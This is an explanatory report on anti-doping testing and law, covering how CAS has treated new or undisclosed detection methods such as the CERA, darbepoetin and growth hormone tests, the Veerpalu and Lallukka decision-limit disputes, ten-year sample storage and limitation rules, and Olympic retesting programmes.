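Salamin, Chappuis and colleagues (2025) explain in *CERA Detection and Stability in Blood Versus Urine* that EPO tests are so complex and slow that testers usually order them only when something else looks suspicious, such as an athlete's blood values. AFLD used blood values and faint urine results to choose which samples to test. USADA had less need to be selective because it could run the THG test on hundreds of stored samples.

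Testing only the samples that look suspicious can miss athletes who doped. Salamin and colleagues describe an athlete who gave blood samples three times, two weeks apart. The serum contained CERA each time, but only the first sample showed the surge in young red blood cells that prompted the test. If the testers had missed that visit, the athlete might have looked like a low priority.

The urine test for EPO had been public for eight years when Riccò failed it, but riders did not know that it worked on CERA. Once his result was public, any rider could stop using the drug or look for another. But riders could not change the blood samples they had given in July, so when Bordry announced in September that these would be retested, before he had the results, the announcement did not help anyone avoid detection. The International Olympic Committee soon decided to retest samples from the Beijing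 Games for CERA too.

In 2024 CERA accounted for 24% of the Lausanne laboratory's positive findings for EPO and similar drugs, although Lamon and colleagues had expected their test to end CERA doping. Salamin and colleagues suggest that some athletes choose CERA because testers still mostly collect urine. The athlete with three positive blood samples had also given urine each time, and all three urine samples tested negative.

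## How undisclosed and new methods have fared before the Court of Arbitration for Sport

CAS has decided several cases in which a laboratory caught an athlete with a new method, or with an old method that turned out to detect a new drug. It has usually accepted the method. The main exception is its 2013 decision to clear Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier, because the prosecution could not show that WADA had set the decision limits for its growth hormone test correctly. These cases strongly support surprising athletes with a test, but they give much weaker support to keeping the test secret once a case has begun.

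### The rules of proof

Under Article 3.1 of the 2027 Code, an anti-doping organisation must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which takes into account how serious the allegation is. WADA places this standard between a balance of probability (more likely than not) and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and compares it to the standard most countries use for professional misconduct. When the athlete has to prove something, a balance of probability is usually enough.

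Article 3.2.1 helps the organisation by requiring the panel to presume that a method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it "after consultation within the relevant scientific community" or if it has been peer reviewed. Either is enough, so an unpublished method could qualify, and the article does not specify how widely WADA must consult. An athlete who wants to dispute the science must first tell WADA and explain why. WADA can then join the case or submit evidence. If the case is before CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert to assist it if WADA asks.

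Article 3.2.2 covers the laboratory's work. The panel presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the laboratory standard, and the athlete can overturn this in two steps:

1. The athlete shows, on a balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the standard.
2. The athlete shows that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive finding, which is easier than showing that it probably did.

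The organisation must then prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the result. This rule helps an athlete challenge careless laboratory work but not a flawed method, because a laboratory can follow a flawed method exactly.

The Asser International Sports Law Blog traces the presumption about methods to the 2015 Code and describes it as a consequence of the Veerpalu case. The prosecuting bodies in the cases from 2002 to 2014 described below could not rely on it.

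### Darbepoetin at the 2002 Winter Olympics

Darbepoetin, which the American company Amgen sells as Aranesp, is a modified form of EPO that stays in the blood longer. Three cross-country skiers tested positive for it at Salt Lake City in February 2002: Johann Mühlegg of Spain, and Larissa Lazutina and Olga Danilova of Russia. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had announced its EPO test in a press release three months earlier, and in January it sent the sports federations the blood values that would lead to a urine test. Athletes did not know that the urine test could also identify darbepoetin. The riders who used CERA in 2008 also did not know that the same kind of test could detect it.

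*CAS 2002/A/370 Lazutina v/ IOC* describes how officials caught Lazutina. They took her blood about an hour before a relay race and found too much haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, so they barred her from starting and asked for a urine sample. Her score on a combination of five blood measurements, which indicates whether something is stimulating red cell production, was 3.37. The threshold for women was 2.35, and nobody else at the Games scored higher. The laboratory reported finding darbepoetin two days later. On 24 February she won the 30 km race while an IOC commission was still considering her case, and the IOC took the medal away the same day.

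Her expert, Nikolay Durmanov, told CAS that the method had not been "validated", by which he meant that scientists had not published and discussed it enough. He did not accept approval at meetings of anti-doping specialists as a substitute for open discussion. The same objection would apply to any undisclosed method.

The IOC called Don Catlin, who ran the laboratory at the Games, and Steve Elliott, the Amgen scientist behind darbepoetin. Catlin said the EPO test needed no modification. Darbepoetin is easy to tell apart from ordinary manufactured EPO because it forms four bands on the gel, several centimetres from those of the ordinary drug. Two more studies Catlin had carried out since the Games also supported the method. The panel ruled that the method was scientifically sound and dismissed the appeal.

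The ruling is less useful as a precedent than it looks, because Lazutina's side presented so little evidence. Durmanov's written statement was a list of questions. Her lawyers tried to add a second expert shortly before the hearing, but they had missed the deadline and would not say what he would testify, so the panel refused. Lazutina did not give evidence. The panel therefore never had to choose between two worked-out scientific accounts of the test.

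Mühlegg objected that the laboratory was not yet accredited for the EPO test when it analysed his samples. According to the case summary in doping.nl's *CAS 2002_A_374 Johann Muehlegg vs IOC*, the panel held that the missing accreditation did not make the laboratory incapable of running the test, and noted that the Olympic rules of the time allowed for advances in scientific knowledge. The ruling helps anyone who wants to introduce a method quickly, since accreditation can take longer than developing the test.

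When another skier challenged the EPO urine test in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2010/A/2041 Y. v. Fédération Internationale de Ski (FIS)* (2010), the panel could point to years of use and to WADA technical documents that set out the method. The same year CAS dismissed an appeal by Davide Rebellin, an Italian cyclist who had lost an Olympic silver medal after a retest found CERA.

### What Veerpalu was allowed to see

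Growth hormone is harder to detect than darbepoetin because the body makes it too, in bursts that can raise its level in the blood as much as 500-fold. A high reading therefore does not prove doping, so WADA's test measures the proportions of the hormone's different forms. The natural hormone is a mixture of molecules of different sizes in fairly steady proportions. The manufactured hormone consists only of the 22-kilodalton version, so injecting it raises that version's share.

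The laboratory measures the ratio of the 22-kilodalton version to the others with two kits that use different antibodies. A violation requires a ratio above the decision limit on both kits in both the A and B samples. CAS ruled on three men whose ratios exceeded the limits in all four measurements.

| | Kit 1 (A) | Kit 2 (A) | Kit 1 (B) | Kit 2 (B) | Outcome at CAS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
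| Andrus Veerpalu | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.00 | Cleared, 2013 |
| Patrick Sinkewitz | 2.45 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 2.34 | Banned, 2014 |
| Juha Lallukka | 3.74 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.65 | Banned, 2014 |
| Men's limit, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.68 | |
| Men's limit, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.87 | |

In January 2011, a WADA officer took blood from Andrus Veerpalu, who had won two Olympic gold medals, at a sports centre in Estonia. The Cologne laboratory reported the sample positive, and the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*.

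Veerpalu's experts wanted to check the test themselves, so they asked for the kits or, failing that, the data behind them, including the validation studies, details of the antibodies and the samples that WADA had used to set the limits. Veerpalu argued that without these he could only assume that the test worked, and that FIS had violated his right to be heard under the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

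FIS replied that no rule required WADA to publish the details of a test. The developers had described how this one worked in a peer-reviewed journal in 2009, and independent experts and accredited laboratories had checked it. FIS said that if anyone could buy the kits, doctors and athletes could reverse-engineer the test and find ways of doping that it would miss.

The panel accepted this argument. It recognised that WADA had chosen to have independent experts and its own laboratories audit the test, to protect it from reverse-engineering. It also held that, because no rule required publication, withholding the data had not impaired Veerpalu's right to be heard. This last step is weak, because even if WADA has no duty to publish the data, it may still have a duty to disclose them in confidence to an athlete facing a three-year ban.

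However, the panel could assess the method itself, using the journal article, WADA's published guidelines, the laboratory's file on the samples and the testimony of the test's developers. The laboratory had also answered written questions from Veerpalu's lawyers before FIS's own hearing, and its answers corrected a ratio that it had mislabelled in the file. The panel concluded that FIS had supplied enough information to review the test, and that the test was reliable.

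Veerpalu also pointed out that the developers made the kits and sold them only to WADA, so a ruling against the test would cost them money. The panel thought it highly unlikely that they would risk their reputations by hiding a fault. The panel may well be right, but the same reasoning would justify trusting almost any expert with a financial interest.

### Why the decision limits failed

WADA had set the limits so that 99.99% of clean samples would fall below them, a percentage known as the test's specificity. A small study will rarely include a value so high that only one clean athlete in 10,000 exceeds it, so WADA's statisticians fitted a curve to the ratios they had and calculated where the 99.99% point should lie. The result depends on how many samples they used, which ones they left out and which curve they chose, and the panel was dissatisfied with all three.

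**Sample size.** The original 2009 study had 300 samples, but many contained too little hormone to use. WADA based everyone's limits on athletes of African descent because they tended to have higher ratios. This was cautious for other athletes, but it left only 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2. A follow-up study added 38 men for kit 2. When WADA published the limits in June 2010, it had 142 usable male samples for that kit in all. Another study, finished after Veerpalu's test, had 352.

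WADA had removed some results from the later data because they looked suspicious or came from known users of growth hormone. Leaving out dopers makes sense, since their ratios would push the limit up. But if WADA also removed clean athletes with naturally high ratios, the limit would be too low. The panel could not tell which samples WADA had excluded or why, and it recommended that future studies record a reason for each exclusion.

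WADA had used a lognormal curve for the original study. Osquel Barroso, a WADA scientist, confirmed this in writing, and another of FIS's experts testified that the larger set of samples fitted the same kind of curve. In December 2012, six months after the hearing, FIS answered a second round of questions from the panel and disclosed that the follow-up studies had used a gamma curve instead, because the lognormal fitted the new data badly. The panel accepted that the lognormal fitted badly, but thought it would have produced significantly higher limits from the new data. It therefore did not accept that the follow-up studies had confirmed the old limits.

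Nobody had peer-reviewed the calculations, and only FIS and WADA knew exactly how WADA had made them. The panel therefore could not rule out that Veerpalu's lowest result, 2.00 on kit 2, was really negative. It lifted the ban, although it remarked that many factors suggested he had taken growth hormone. It also ordered FIS to pay him 10,000 Swiss francs towards his costs, partly because FIS had disclosed the change of curve so late.

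The same panel let WADA withhold the kits but refused to rely on a calculation of the limits that WADA had not properly explained. The difference is that outside reviewers had examined a published account of how the test worked, whereas the panel had no comparable account of the calculation.

### What 99.99% means

If 99.99% of clean samples test negative, 10,000 clean samples will produce one false positive on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one. The panel worried about small studies because they are unlikely to include such rare results. A group of 48 clean athletes has only about a 0.5% chance of including anyone above the true 99.99% point, and a group of 352 has about a 3.5% chance. Any estimate of that point therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the highest ratio measured.

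A small difference in specificity can greatly change how much a positive result should be trusted. FIS told the panel that laboratories had run more than 10,000 of these tests and found 12 positives. With a specificity of 99.99%, about one of the 12 would be false. At 99.9%, the expected number of false positives would be ten, and most of the accused athletes could be innocent.

FIS's figures suggest that the true rate was much closer to WADA's claim. Four of the 12 athletes had admitted using growth hormone, one had medical permission to take it, and three had accepted the result without protest. If those eight results were true positives, there were at most four false positives in about 10,000 tests, a specificity of roughly 99.96%. Veerpalu objected that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban, or accept a result because they can't afford to fight it. His objection is fair for some of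 the eight, but probably not for all of them.

Requiring both kits to be positive further protects clean athletes. But a false positive is still more likely than the one in 100 million obtained by multiplying the two error rates, because both kits measure the same blood, and someone with an unusual natural mixture of the hormone might score high on each.

### Sinkewitz and Lallukka

After the Veerpalu ruling, anti-doping bodies stopped routine growth hormone testing for more than a year. Owen, in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume*, reported in August 2014 that WADA had published revised limits and allowed testing to resume. CAS banned Patrick Sinkewitz in February 2014, before the revised limits came out, although FasterSkier wrote that the Veerpalu ruling had effectively prevented further prosecutions under the old ones.

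The prosecution of Juha Lallukka succeeded because WADA had carried out new studies. The usual account gives the same reason for later prosecutions in general, but it is wrong about Patrick Sinkewitz's. In *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur Deutschland v. Patrick Sinkewitz*, the German anti-doping agency repeatedly asked the panel to admit WADA's new study of the limits. The panel refused, even after the agency reported that the study was ready two weeks before the hearing.

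Sinkewitz, a German cyclist with an earlier doping ban, had already won before a German tribunal, which found in 2012 that WADA had not documented its limits well enough. CAS reversed that decision, pointing out that the limits appeared in WADA guidelines, which are recommendations. Laboratories use the limits to decide which results to report, but the limits do not define doping, so an athlete could be guilty even if they were unreliable.

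The panel then asked the expert witnesses to ignore the limits and say whether Sinkewitz's ratios showed doping. Six scientists, including heads of accredited laboratories and a developer of the test, said they did. His own experts replied that there was too little data to rule out a false positive. The panel believed the agency's witnesses because of their experience with the test, and banned him for eight years.

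This is hard to reconcile with the Veerpalu ruling, in which the panel required FIS to prove every aspect of the test, including the limits. The Sinkewitz panel distinguished the earlier case as borderline, but it compared Veerpalu's 2.00 on kit 2 with 1.81, the limit for kit 1. Sinkewitz's lowest ratio was 2.34, so he was further from the limit, though not by a huge margin. And if nobody has established how high a clean athlete's ratio can go, an expert's judgment that a result is abnormal lacks that evidence too. The agency's witnesses also had much more experience in doping analysis than Sinkewitz's did, which is one effect of keeping a test inside a closed group of laboratories.

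Lallukka, a Finnish skier, had asked for his case to wait until the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decided Veerpalu's. Two Finnish bodies then cleared him, relying on that ruling, and WADA appealed. By the time CAS ruled on the appeal in *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), statisticians in Montreal and Paris had analysed 21,943 screened samples, including 5,092 from men tested with kit 2. They listed the data they had excluded, from nine athletes who had confessed or accepted their bans, but kept the results of three athletes who were contesting theirs, however extreme those results were. A journal had accepted their paper after peer review.

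The panel went through each objection from the Veerpalu case and found that the paper answered them all. It said its job was to decide whether the scientists' conclusions followed soundly from the facts, not to repeat their work. Lallukka suggested that his ratios might have a natural explanation but offered no evidence. The panel said he had not proved this to its "comfortable satisfaction", a higher standard than athletes normally have to meet, although without evidence he would have failed a lower one too. CAS banned him for two years. WADA said the decision "fully answers all the issues" from the earlier case (Associated Press, *WADA says HGH test validated by skier's ban*, 2014).

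The new study also showed that the doubts about kit 2 had been reasonable. The men's limit for kit 1 stayed at 1.81, but the limit for kit 2 rose from 1.68 to 1.87. The Lallukka panel called the old and new figures quite close, and Lallukka's ratio of 2.65 was above both. Veerpalu's ratio of 2.00 would also still have been too high, but an athlete with a ratio of 1.75 on kit 2 would have tested positive under the old limit and negative under the new one.

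Lallukka argued that it was unfair to judge a sample from 2011 by limits published in 2014. The panel disagreed because the limits are evidence of doping, not rules that define it, and the ban on retroactive rules does not cover evidence. This reasoning helps anyone who stores samples, because it lets a tribunal interpret an old sample with newer science. It is harder to reconcile with the laboratory standard's current rule that laboratories may not apply a stricter limit to samples collected before that limit took effect.

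### The position since 2015

An athlete in Veerpalu's position would have a harder task now that the presumption is in the Code. If WADA had approved the limits after consulting scientists, the panel would start by assuming they were valid. The athlete could still win by exposing small samples and a change of curve, but would have to find out about them first. In Veerpalu's case, the change of curve emerged only because the panel, which thought FIS had to prove its case, kept asking questions. A panel that starts by presuming the limits valid has less reason to keep asking.

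CAS has continued to accept new methods. In March 2019 it upheld WADA's cases against two Ukrainian athletes, Olesia Povh and Olha Zemliak, which rested on abnormal testosterone levels in their blood serum. WADA (2019) said the laboratories had used a newly developed method and called the decision "unprecedented".

### Has CAS upheld secrecy?

CAS has never required sports bodies to warn athletes about what a test can find, so on this point its awards support the use of undisclosed tests. None of the skiers who tested positive for darbepoetin escaped punishment on the grounds that they had thought the drug was undetectable.

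In each of these cases, the athlete knew how the method worked by the time of the hearing and could question the people who ran it. The cases therefore do not show that an organisation can convict someone with a method it refuses to explain. The EPO test was public before the Salt Lake City Games, and Catlin described in detail at the hearing how it identified darbepoetin. The developers of the growth hormone test had published its main features nearly two years before Veerpalu gave his sample.

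Veerpalu's case comes closest to approving secrecy, because the panel let WADA withhold the kits and the underlying validation data from him. An organisation could cite the case to justify withholding materials that would help people beat a test, if the method had been described in a peer-reviewed publication and checked by independent experts. A wholly unpublished method would not meet the first condition. The outcome is also a warning, because FIS lost on the part of the science it had explained least.

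FIS had argued for a more lenient approach, citing the case of Floyd Landis, the American cyclist who lost his 2006 Tour de France title for using testosterone. As FIS described that award, a panel should not review a method's validation if the laboratory is accredited to use it. That rule would protect almost any secret test, because the athlete could challenge only how the laboratory carried it out. The Veerpalu panel agreed that it should not second-guess accreditation, but it still required FIS to prove that the test was scientifically reliable.

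As a compromise, an independent expert could examine the confidential data and report to the panel without showing the data to the athlete. The 2027 Code provides for a scientific expert to help the panel, but it does not state that the expert may see evidence withheld from the athlete. No panel in these cases tested such an arrangement.

### The independence of CAS

How much weight these rulings deserve depends partly on whether CAS is independent. Athletes have to accept its authority to compete, and they must choose arbitrators from a list drawn up by the council that runs it, where sports organisations have strong influence. Critics say this favours the sports bodies, which appear before CAS repeatedly, while most athletes appear once.

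The doping awards show how small the group of arbitrators can be. Luigi Fumagalli presided over both the 2010 EPO appeal and the Lallukka case, and Quentin Byrne-Sutton sat with him in each. Dirk-Reiner Martens sat in the Lazutina case and later in Sinkewitz's, where the German agency had nominated him. Sinkewitz objected to Martens, but the council rejected the objection. Repeat appointments do not prove bias, and arbitrators who have learned how one drug test works may ask better questions about the next. Veerpalu's victory also shows that a panel can rule against WADA's science when the stakes are high.

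Switzerland's highest court can set aside a CAS award only on narrow grounds, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with basic public policy, and it does not re-examine the chemical evidence. Lazutina and Danilova both appealed to the court. It rejected their appeals in judgments that doping.nl dates to 27 May 2003, and held that CAS was sufficiently independent of the IOC.

The European Court of Human Rights considered the question in 2018, in a case brought by Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater whom CAS had banned over abnormal blood values. A majority found that CAS was independent enough. But the court also held that Pechstein was entitled to the full guarantees of a fair trial because she had no real choice about going to arbitration, and that CAS had violated those guarantees by refusing her a public hearing.

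Two judgments in 2025 went further. In July the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Caster Semenya, the South African runner who had challenged athletics' rules on testosterone levels. It found that the Swiss court should have examined her case more rigorously because she had been obliged to go to CAS. In August, in a dispute between the Belgian football club Seraing and FIFA, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that courts in EU countries must be able to review whether CAS awards comply with fundamental EU law.

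These judgments weaken the part of the Veerpalu ruling that most favours secrecy, although none of them was about an undisclosed test. In 2013 the panel described the Convention's right to a fair trial as "only partially relevant" to arbitration. After Pechstein's case, a panel could not say that about an athlete who had to accept CAS arbitration. Someone convicted today on data that only WADA had seen would have a stronger argument for disclosure than Veerpalu had, and could make it in more courts.

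## Storing samples for ten years

Laboratories have to keep a negative urine sample for only three months, so most retests depend on someone asking for longer storage. Anti-doping rules allow samples to be stored for up to ten years. The rules also give sports bodies ten years to notify an athlete of a violation, and a case can continue past that deadline if they sent the notice in time.

### What laboratories have to keep

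Article 5.3.7 of the 2027 laboratory standard sets minimum storage periods, which run from the day the laboratory reports its result.

| Sample | Storage | After a negative | After a positive |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Urine | Frozen, −15°C or colder | 3 months | 6 months |
| Serum or plasma (blood without its cells) | Frozen, −15°C or colder | 3 months | 6 months |
| Dried blood spots | Frozen, −15°C or colder | 6 months | 6 months |
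| Whole blood | Refrigerated | 1 month | 3 months |

If the laboratory analyses the B sample, the minimum storage period restarts when it reports that result. If the laboratory learns during this period that someone is disputing or investigating a result, it must keep both bottles until further notice.

Some evidence of doping, such as EPO-type drugs and the signs of a blood transfusion, decays faster than the rest, according to WADA. It warns that a B sample may fail to confirm a correct A result because the drug has broken down in storage. The laboratory must therefore move the B tube to −70°C or colder when a first screen of serum or plasma suggests doping.

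Only urine, serum, plasma and dried blood spots can go into long-term storage. Because whole blood is excluded, nobody will be able to repeat an athlete's blood cell count later, although the laboratory must keep the data for ten years.

Laboratories may also keep the raw readings from their instruments. A mass spectrometer can record signals from many more molecules than the chemist was looking for. If researchers later learn what trace a new drug leaves, the laboratory can search the old readings for it without thawing the sample. A suspicious signal can then justify retesting the sample itself. Searching the readings takes little work and helps the laboratory choose which samples to retest, but it works only if the original instrument picked up the trace.

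### Moving samples into long-term storage

A sample can stay at the laboratory, move to another laboratory or go to an outside storage facility run by the laboratory or a sports body. An outside facility must hold an ISO accreditation or certification and, if a sports body runs it, must also be about as secure as a laboratory. Whoever holds the samples must keep an unbroken chain of custody, and the organisation that ordered the test keeps the paperwork from the day of collection.

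The rules for transport are stricter for the B sample. When samples leave the laboratory without a staff member watching them, the laboratory can reseal each A bottle or seal the whole box, and it needs no outside witness. Each B bottle must travel under its own seal. If the laboratory has already opened a B bottle, it must reseal it in front of the athlete, the athlete's representative or an independent witness. The stricter rules make sense because the B sample is the athlete's main protection against a mistake with the A sample. That protection depends on the seals working, and Russian officials secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles at the 2014 Winter Olympics.

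The standard requires long-term storage at an "appropriate" temperature but doesn't specify a figure. An athlete can complain that a sample got too warm, but a tribunal has to consider this only if the heat could have caused the positive result. That is hard to argue for most synthetic drugs, because heat is more likely to break them down than to produce them.

### Who chooses the samples and who pays

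Under WADA's testing standard for 2027, a sample belongs to the organisation that ordered the test, not to the athlete. That organisation must have a written strategy for deciding which samples to keep. It must give priority to samples that might suit an upcoming testing method, and to those recommended for storage by a laboratory or by the experts who monitor athletes' blood and steroid profiles. Medals, records and unexpectedly good performances are also reasons to keep a sample. If the organisation rejects the experts' advice to store a sample, or discards a stored one early without retesting it, it must record the reason in WADA's database.

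This leaves a national agency in charge of evidence against its own country's athletes. But any other organisation with authority over the athlete may ask the laboratory to store a sample, and may ask the sample's owner to hand it over. Under Article 6.6 of the 2027 Code, WADA and the organisation that ordered the test can each direct a retest, and anyone else needs permission from one of them. WADA can also take possession of any sample without notice.

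Whoever asks for longer storage pays for it. An organisation that takes over a sample also pays for shipping, any retest and any case that follows. A laboratory may keep samples on its own initiative, but it then pays for the storage and still needs approval to retest them. These costs give small agencies a reason not to keep samples, most of which will never test positive.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has reduced this problem for the Olympics. It has kept samples from every Games since Athens in 2004, according to the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*, and in 2019 it gave the ITA the job of choosing which to retest. Samples from the months before a Games were less likely to be kept, because dozens of federations and national agencies collect them. These samples are arguably more valuable, because the ITA (2026) calls those months the most critical period for testing,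 and an athlete who expects a test at the Games can stop taking a drug beforehand.

The IOC therefore approved a budget of up to $5 million over ten years to store samples taken before the Tokyo Games, and estimated that the programme could hold 22,000 of them. That is about $227 a sample, or $23 a year. Ten years of storage would add at most a little over a quarter to the cost of a test, which is estimated at $800 or more. The $5 million is a spending limit and doesn't cover retests. The IOC also saw a use for the samples when a medallist is disqualified, because officials can recheck the next athlete in line before handing over the medal.

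The ITA built a central store for the programme and had it ready by December 2020. Federations and national agencies send samples there free of charge and choose which ones to send. They keep ownership of the samples and can ask for a retest at any time, which the ITA then arranges with an accredited laboratory (ITA, 2020). The scheme continued for the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. The ITA also uses the store for samples from the Games themselves, and plans to keep all 3,053 samples from the 2026 Winter Olympics for up to ten years.

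### The limitation period

Article 17 of the 2027 Code bars a case unless the organisation notifies the athlete, or makes a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. An athlete therefore cannot avoid a case by moving house or ignoring letters. The article does not require a hearing or a decision within the ten years.

The early Codes allowed eight years to bring a doping case. According to *Prosecuting historic doping*, the 2015 Code raised this to ten as part of a general toughening of penalties. The Code treats the limitation period as procedural, and new procedural rules apply to old violations, though new definitions of doping do not. The longer period therefore also covered samples already in storage, unless the eight years had run out before the 2015 Code took effect.

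For example, the deadline for a sample taken at the Beijing Games in August 2008 moved from August 2016 to August 2018. The deadline for a sample taken at the Athens Games in August 2004 had already passed in 2012, so that case stayed closed. The 2027 Code has the same transitional rule, but it makes little difference because the period is still ten years.

The storage limit is also ten years. Both limits normally run from the day of collection, because that is when the drug was present. When the ITA announced its sample store, it counted from the first analysis instead, which would make the period slightly too long. In practice a sample is useful for less than ten years, because the laboratory has to test it and the organisation has to notify the athlete before the deadline.

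### Soslan Daurov's case

Soslan Daurov, a Belarusian wrestler, finished 15th in his weight class at the 2016 Rio Olympics. The first-instance proceedings in his case ended more than ten years after he gave his doping sample.

- **12 August 2016:** The IOC collected his sample outside competition. The laboratory reported it negative.
- **22 January 2026:** The ITA announced a group of positives from Rio retests, including Daurov's, and said that it had already informed the athletes.
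- **12 August 2026:** Ten years had passed since collection.
- **18 September 2026:** The CAS Anti-Doping Division found that he had committed a violation and disqualified his Rio results.
- **20 October 2026:** The ITA published the outcome.

The decision came 37 days after the ten-year deadline, but the case was in time because Daurov had received notice at least 202 days before the deadline. The IOC's (2016) rules for the Rio Games governed the case. They have their own article on limitation, and sports bodies must adopt the Code's ten-year rule without changing its substance.

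The retest had found a trace of DHCMT, an anabolic steroid, and the tribunal held Daurov guilty of both presence and use. The deadline for charging use can be earlier than the deadline for charging presence, because presence dates from the day of the sample and the athlete may have taken the steroid weeks before. This did not matter for Daurov unless he had last taken the drug before late January 2016, but it could matter if an athlete is notified only days before the deadline.

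When the ITA (2023) launched the Rio programme, it planned to retest samples from athletes who were still competing before the 2024 Games, retest the rest in 2025, and complete every case by July 2026. It missed that target with Daurov. Another notice came closer to the ten-year limit. The ITA (2026) announced a weightlifter's positive on 27 March 2026, from a sample taken on 13 August 2016. Waiting gives chemists the most time to improve their methods, but a laboratory fault or a disputed address near the deadline could lose the case.

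The 2027 standard prohibits storing an identifiable sample for more than ten years, but it also requires laboratories to keep a disputed sample until further notice. It does not specify which rule applies when a case starts late and the ten years run out before the hearing. The sensible reading is that the laboratory should keep the sample, because the athlete may still want the B sample analysed.

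### Better instruments and stricter limits

A laboratory that retests an old sample uses today's methods. It can look for a trace that nobody knew about when the athlete gave the sample, or use an instrument that detects much smaller amounts. The ITA (2026) attributes most of the January positives to such advances, particularly new ways to detect the traces that steroids leave in the body.

Article 1.1.2(c) of the laboratory standard bars laboratories from applying a stricter limit to an earlier sample. It covers both decision limits and minimum reporting levels, the concentrations below which a laboratory does not report certain drugs. Suppose the limit for a drug is 15 units when an athlete gives a sample in 2027, and WADA lowers it to 10 in 2029. A laboratory that retests the sample in 2030 and measures 12 units must report it as negative and record the details in a comment.

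Other parts of a case follow different versions of the rules.

| Question | Version that applies to an old sample |
|---|---|
| Was the drug banned? | The Prohibited List on the day of collection |
| Which methods can the laboratory use? | Those available at the retest |
| What is the limit for the drug? | The one at collection, or a later one if it is higher |
| How long is the ban? | The Code at the time of the violation, unless the panel applies a milder later rule |
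| Is the case in time? | The current limitation period, unless an earlier one had already run out |

Instruments and limits are treated differently because a better instrument only reveals what the athlete did, whereas a lower limit changes which results count as doping. An athlete who took a banned steroid broke the rules whether or not anyone could detect it, but a laboratory would not have reported an athlete whose level was under the limit in 2027.

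The distinction is less clear for decision limits on natural substances such as growth hormone. WADA sets those limits to separate doping from natural variation, so a lower limit may simply reflect better evidence about what is natural. The Lallukka panel applied newer limits to his sample, and it could probably do the same under the current rule because none of them was stricter than before. But under the panel's reasoning, it could also have applied stricter limits.

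Prosecutors may also be able to get around the rule. It controls what the laboratory reports, but the organisation still learns from the comment what the laboratory measured. In the Sinkewitz case, CAS convicted an athlete on expert opinion without relying on the limits, so an organisation might try to charge an athlete with use based on those measurements. A panel could well object that this defeats the purpose of Article 1.1.2(c).

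The rule makes no difference for most banned drugs, because they have no limit to lower. If the instrument used in 2016 missed a faint trace of a steroid in an athlete's sample, the athlete has no protection if a retest finds it in 2026.

### Why the limit is ten years

Privacy is one reason to limit how long samples are stored. Urine and blood can reveal illnesses, pregnancy and ancestry, and the Code allows DNA profiling for anti-doping purposes. Most stored samples come from athletes who will never face a charge. After ten years, a laboratory can keep a sample only if it removes everything that directly identifies the athlete. The laboratory then needs the athlete's consent to use the sample for research, but not to check the quality of its own work, and it may not try to identify the athlete.

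Decay is a weaker reason for a time limit. It usually helps the athlete, because a drug that has broken down gives a negative result. It can occasionally cause a false positive, and under the standard, laboratories are to consider whether microbes or chemical changes could explain a positive result. This risk is a reason to check old samples carefully rather than throw them away on a fixed date.

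The strongest objection to late cases is that athletes find it harder to defend themselves as time passes. An athlete who wants a shorter ban usually has to explain how the drug got into their body. Ten years later, the supplement bottle has gone, the shop may have closed and the team doctor may not remember. An athlete who took a contaminated product in good faith could therefore receive the same ban as one who doped deliberately. Many athletes have retired by then, so the ban itself may have little effect on them, but they still lose their results and reputation.

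One argument for storing samples longer than ten years is that an athlete who finished behind a doped rival has lost the medal whether the proof arrives after nine years or eleven. *Prosecuting historic doping* calls the 2015 change "an opportunity missed". Retesting in the Rio programme was still finding positives in the tenth year, which gives this argument some support. But the ITA chose to do much of the retesting late, so the timing does not show how many more positives would be found in an eleventh or twelfth year.

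An alternative is to keep the ten-year limit but make an exception for athletes who hid their doping. In 2012, when the limit was eight years, USADA disqualified Lance Armstrong's results back to August 1998 on the ground that he had fraudulently concealed his doping. Such an exception would not require storing every athlete's urine for longer, but it works best where witnesses or documents can prove the case, because by then the sample is usually gone. It could also leave the limit with little effect, since almost everyone who dopes conceals it.

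## Retesting Olympic samples from Beijing, London and Rio

Retests of stored samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Olympics caught far more athletes than the tests at the Games themselves. The IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2019) lists seven violations from tests during the Beijing Games and 65 from retests. London's original tests produced nine violations, and retests eventually produced 73. The 2016 Rio Games produced eight violations at the time and only 11 positive retests by March 2026. These figures leave out cases that other organisations handled. The Beijing and London retests caught so many more athletes mainly because laboratories had learned to detect several popular steroids for weeks after a dose instead of days.

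### How officials choose samples

Every retest uses up urine, so officials have to ration it. In a fact sheet, the IOC (2017) said it preferred to wait for new tests unless it had good reason to suspect a particular group of athletes. It planned to keep many London samples until near the end of the storage period, in case chemists found better ways to detect EPO-type drugs, blood transfusions or small peptides. But waiting may let a doped athlete compete at another Games.

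The first Beijing retests followed the introduction of a new test for CERA. In October 2008, days after the CERA positives from the Tour de France, the IOC decided to retest all its Beijing blood samples. Wynn noted in *2008 Olympics blood samples to be tested for CERA* that this covered every sport. The IOC's medical director also said that about ten urine samples had looked suspicious without meeting WADA's criteria for a positive, and that the IOC would probably retest them (TSR, *Une dizaine de résultats suspects à Pékin*, 2008).

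The retesting effort was much larger in 2016 because the Rio Games were approaching, the IOC's eight-year storage period for Beijing samples was about to end, and evidence of organised doping in Russia was growing. The IOC spent months gathering intelligence with WADA and the sports federations. It began with 454 Beijing samples, concentrating on athletes who might compete in Rio (Dopinglist, *31 athletes from 6 sports and 12 countries tests positive*), and then widened the search to medallists. The next batch of positives, reported that July, came from 45 athletes, 31 of them medallists (Wilson 2016, *IOC*).

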